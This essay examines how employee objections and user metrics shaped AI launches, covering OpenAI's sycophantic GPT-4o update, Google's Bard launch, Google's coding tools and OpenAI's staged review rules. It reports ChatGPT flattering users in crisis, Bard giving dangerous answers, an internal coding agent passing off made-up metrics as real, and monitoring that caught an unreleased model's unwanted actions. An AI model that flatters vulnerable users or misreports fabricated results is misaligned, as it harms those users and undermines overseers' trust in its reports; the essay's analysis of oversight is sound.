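For their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers produced many candidates for the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, which OpenAI then A/B tested on some of its users. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

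Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company calls a vibe check. A team member told the journalists that HH had seemed off to them because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the disagreement, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour generally looked good. Managers had to decide whether a feeling that some testers couldn't back up with numbers was reason enough to hold back an update that users liked, and they chose to release it. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's explanation, thought the biggest mistake was putting the test results ahead of the testers' vibe checks.

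The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, about opening a soggy cereal cafe, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one from a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. Another user said that after an hour of conversation ChatGPT was insisting they were a messenger from God.

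By Sunday OpenAI could see that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, released in March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying in this way. OpenAI kept the March version anyway, because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Users had complained loudly about a sudden increase in flattery, and most of the pressure on OpenAI ended once that increase was reversed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and describe harm that continued through the spring and summer.

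### Why the A/B test looked good

The A/B test showed that users liked the update. It couldn't show that they liked it partly because it flattered them, since a flattering model and a helpful one would both have scored well. In Hirschman's terms, the test showed that customers weren't about to leave, so managers who relied on exit alone would have made the same decision.

Average scores also hide harm to a small minority. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 560,000 people. An A/B test on 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and it would count them as satisfied if they came back every day.

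For these users, more frequent daily return may even indicate worse outcomes. Before the April episode, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of another 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, a company that rewards frequent return will count these people among its successes.

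### A hunch from professional testers

The testers were right about the April update, but it isn't clear how well they understood the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but described it more vaguely in their formal feedback. In that case, the managers who made the decision were never told that the problem was sycophancy, which was the most useful part of the complaint.

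These testers were also in a better position than most employees who complain. Their job was to try each new model and judge it, so they didn't have to organise or risk annoying anybody by speaking up unasked. And they were judging how the model would treat other people, whereas an engineer stuck with a bad coding tool complains about her own work. The episode is therefore good evidence that employees can notice problems that don't show up in user figures, but it is weak evidence on whether being stuck with a model makes them better at complaining.

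We also don't know how often the testers were wrong, because OpenAI hasn't published a record of their earlier objections. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. If the testers had been uneasy about all five, their unease about this one would have meant very little.

Customers got the model corrected within days by complaining. Two days is too short for monthly churn to show anything, and in its explanation OpenAI mentioned early usage and users' feedback but not cancellations. Still, the people complaining could leave, and the company was embarrassed in public, so fear of losing customers may well have made it act faster.

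Customers had given an even earlier warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked some of his senior staff to look into it. The senders were delighted with the product, so measures of dissatisfaction would have missed them.

### Google's launch of Bard

Google had overruled much plainer objections two years earlier. Before it opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, it asked about 80,000 employees to try it, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. The original Bloomberg report, republished by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers.

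One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have ended in a crash. A third thought its answers about scuba diving could kill people. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

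Google's formal reviewers also objected. Members of its responsible innovation group submitted a risk evaluation saying Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. According to people familiar with the matter, Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled them. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited "experimental" launch. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reports one former employee's allegation that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses, which is hard to reconcile with her account.

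Bard had no customers yet, so Google had no user figures to compare with its staff's judgement. Its leaders were looking at ChatGPT's figures instead. They had declared a "code red" in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because they feared for Google's position. The prospect of losing customers to a rival mattered more to them than the judgement of thousands of employees who had tried Bard.

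The objections may still have had some effect. The senior leaders attached conditions to the launch, including stronger guardrails and disclaimers, which they might not have done if the staff trial had gone well. Some employees thought Google had checked Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Others had long wanted to release new technology early because they believed public feedback would improve it faster.

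People who worked on AI ethics at Google told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. Several employees complained that new community guidelines had restricted the mailing lists and channels where they used to voice doubts. People may be less candid in a company's next trial if it asked 80,000 of them for their opinion and then launched despite objections.

### Google's coding models

Google's engineers were unhappy with its AI again in 2026, this time because they had to use it themselves. Their unhappiness led to the dispute about access to Claude and to a new team to improve Google's coding models. Android Authority described the team in April, citing a report by The Information. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously led pretraining at Google DeepMind, ran it, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were also involved.

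Google probably began the effort because its engineers compared its models with Claude. The Information reported that DeepMind engineers' preference for Claude had prompted it. Lost sales can't have been the direct reason, because part of the plan was to build models trained on Google's private code, which Google reportedly can't release to customers. Managers could also see that AI wrote about half of Google's code in February and nearly all of Anthropic's. In a memo, Brin urged staff to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and presented this as part of a final sprint against competitors.

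The engineers could make this comparison because some of them were allowed to use Claude. If Google had kept everyone on Gemini, the engineers could have said that it was bad at long coding tasks, but not that another company had already done better. Managers can easily take the first complaint for impatience with a young technology. A limited right of exit probably made the engineers' voice more persuasive here, even though Google lost no money when they used Claude.

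Employees also made many ordinary complaints. 404 Media saw dozens of memes mocking AI on Memegen, an internal Google message board, most posted around the company's annual conference in May. One employee estimated that colleagues had shared between several hundred and a few thousand in the past year, with more whenever Google announced a product, updated a model or had trouble with Jetski, its internal coding tool. Memes are a good example of what O'Donnell called horizontal voice, and managers can hardly avoid seeing them.

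Some of these jokes described specific bugs. In one, an employee asked Jetski where it had got the metrics in a report, and Jetski replied that another agent had simulated them, meaning they were made up. More than 400 people upvoted the joke. A trainer could learn from it exactly what the model had done wrong, whereas she could learn from a meme about "slop" only that colleagues were fed up.

The memes that 404 Media describes appeared after Google had formed the team, so they can't have prompted its creation. Earlier memes may have contributed, but nobody has reported that they did.

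Meanwhile, the official figures looked better and better. By May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was saying that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code. An employee told 404 Media that people were under pressure to inflate how long a project would have taken without AI. He said that AI had made code quick to write, but that testing, human review and other steps had become the bottleneck. He could easily generate 100 pieces of work, he said, but finishing them took as long as ever. A count of AI-generated code can rise even if the engineers who must check it are no better off.

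Another employee said constant changes of direction had left him burnt out and unmotivated. He was applying for other jobs but hadn't found one, so for now he could use voice but not exit.

Google told 404 Media that it encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools and keeps refining them in response. It responded quickly to the comparison with Claude, but it's less clear how far it caught up. Five months after news of the team, Google gave all its engineers a quota for using Claude, and some employees still doubted Gemini 4's coding ability when it came out that month.

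### Objections that worked

Bard and the April update are well known because Google and OpenAI ignored warnings and the launches went badly. If managers had listened, there would have been no bad launch to report. Employees would have had little reason to call a journalist, and the companies might not have wanted to reveal that they had nearly released something harmful.

This can distort the record badly. Suppose employees object to 40 planned releases. Managers change or stop 30 of them and go ahead with the other ten, six of which go wrong in public. If only one of the 30 successful objections becomes known, outsiders will see six failures and one success and conclude that managers hardly ever listen, when in fact they listened three times out of four. Outsiders would also miss the four objections that managers ignored without any public trouble, some of which may have been mistaken.

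The opposite bias exists too, because companies like to publish stories in which their safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work by itself for very long periods. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access. This is the clearest public case in which staff use led to a repair before release. But OpenAI credits close monitoring of that use, and doesn't mention whether anybody complained.

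Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, mentioned other cases when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that many more times its requests for information had caused a delay. He said that nobody had pushed back. He didn't say which models were involved, so it's impossible to tell whether employees' worries had reached the committee or its members had thought of the questions themselves.

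In an older case, from 2020, the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to run chatbot companions, and some users came to depend on them emotionally. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered people in distress and found some of its guidance disturbing. Employees argued about the case in memos and on Slack, and some thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. The staff's worries came before the new policy and probably influenced it, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say what decided the matter. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would lift the ban for adults.

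| Case | Who objected, and to what | What exit they had | What the figures said | What changed, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2020–21 | Policy researchers, to emotional dependence and bad advice | They could resign; they weren't the app's users | Use of the app was booming | The companies parted, and OpenAI changed its policy in 2021 |
| Bard, 2023 | Staff who tried it and risk reviewers, to false and dangerous answers | They could stop trying it, or resign | None for Bard; ChatGPT was growing very fast | Google launched about a month after the "please do not launch" note, with disclaimers |
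| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers, to a manner that felt off | Only another job, since testing was their work | Users preferred it and came back more often | OpenAI launched it, then began withdrawing it within four days because of users' complaints |
| Google's coding models, 2026 | Engineers, to weaker coding than Claude's and invented results | Claude for some at DeepMind; an exception or another job for most | AI was writing more and more of the code | A new team by April; Claude for all engineers in September |
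| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Nobody named; monitoring of staff use revealed unwanted actions | Not disclosed | Existing tests had missed the problem | OpenAI paused access, then restored it after repairs, all before 20 July |

The speeds in the table aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI could reverse the April update by going back to a model it already had, while Google had no better coding model of its own.

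Managers in these cases don't seem to have sided with whoever could most easily leave. The Google engineers with access to Claude got a response, but so did Krueger, whose only exit was to resign. The ignored objectors all wanted to stop a launch while their company was competing hard for users, whereas the Google engineers and their managers both wanted a better model.

### Letting staff judgement stop a launch

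After the April episode, OpenAI changed its rules so that a similar objection might stop a launch. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress. In May 2025 it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteer users try a model before release.

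It's reasonable to act on a hunch that is usually wrong if acting on it does little harm. Suppose that ten in every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers object to seven of those ten and to 18 of the 90 sound ones. They are then right about only seven of their 25 objections, or 28 percent. Holding back all 25 updates for further checks is still worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as delaying a sound one (18 divided by 7). Delaying a personality change by a week would probably harm OpenAI much less than the April episode did.

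The calculation changes if testers object to most updates. If they were uneasy about 63 of the 90 sound updates, a faulty release would have to do nine times as much harm as a delay to justify acting on their objections. So a company that lets hunches block a launch needs to record all of them, including the ones that were wrong.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has followed its new rule. Georgetown Law pointed out three months later that the company had published only general descriptions of its repairs and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. OpenAI also kept tracking the kind of figure it had wrongly relied on. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether users got what they came for, but still looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

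That figure soon conflicted with the staff's judgement again. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford who tested both with the charity Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems. But in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, but still retired GPT-4o four months later despite many users' protests.

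### Who has the last word

Google had a formal review in 2023, but it made little difference because the people who wanted to launch could overrule it. In some areas, such as child safety, a product had to score 100 percent, but Gennai suggested in a meeting that 80 or 85 percent might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products.

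OpenAI has more layers of review for severe risks, such as a model helping with cyberattacks. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. Top management may accept or reject the advice, and Kolter's committee oversees the decision. Ordinary employees can supply evidence but don't control the process.

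OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary. During the staff stage, employees use the model for their actual work, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI uses what it learns about the model's behaviour to decide about release. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI also reviews the warnings that its monitoring produced while staff were using them.

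Under this arrangement, employees run into a model's faults while it has no paying customers, so there are no good retention figures to cite against them. The arrangement should work best for faults in coding and other office work, and less well for flattery like HH's.

It's less clear what happens to an employee's complaint during the middle stage. Much of the evidence the summary describes comes from monitoring and tests, some of which replay records of staff sessions with Codex. After something has gone wrong, any employee has one explicit right, which is to propose that OpenAI disclose the incident publicly. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Disclosure could embarrass the company into fixing the problem, but this right doesn't let anyone stop a release. The document is a few weeks old, so there is no record yet of its effect.

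OpenAI may soon ask for written arguments as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. The requirement would help critics by making the people who want to go ahead prove their point. But those people could cite good test results, as they could have done for HH, and a tester who thinks the model seems a bit off would still have no result to cite.

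Within this system, the evidence of real power is strongest for Kolter's committee, which got its two delays. Not For Private Gain doubts that it can use that power often. The committee's members are part-time directors, it has no publicly known staff of its own, and as of September everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

Formal reviews also depend on employees being willing to tell reviewers what they have noticed. In October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they write that employees could previously raise safety concerns and disagree openly, but that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. Accounts of why OpenAI fired them differ, and they deny being the source of a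 leak to the press. If they are right that their former colleagues are afraid, OpenAI will probably lose its vaguest warnings first, because a tester who can say only that a model feels wrong has very little evidence to defend herself with.
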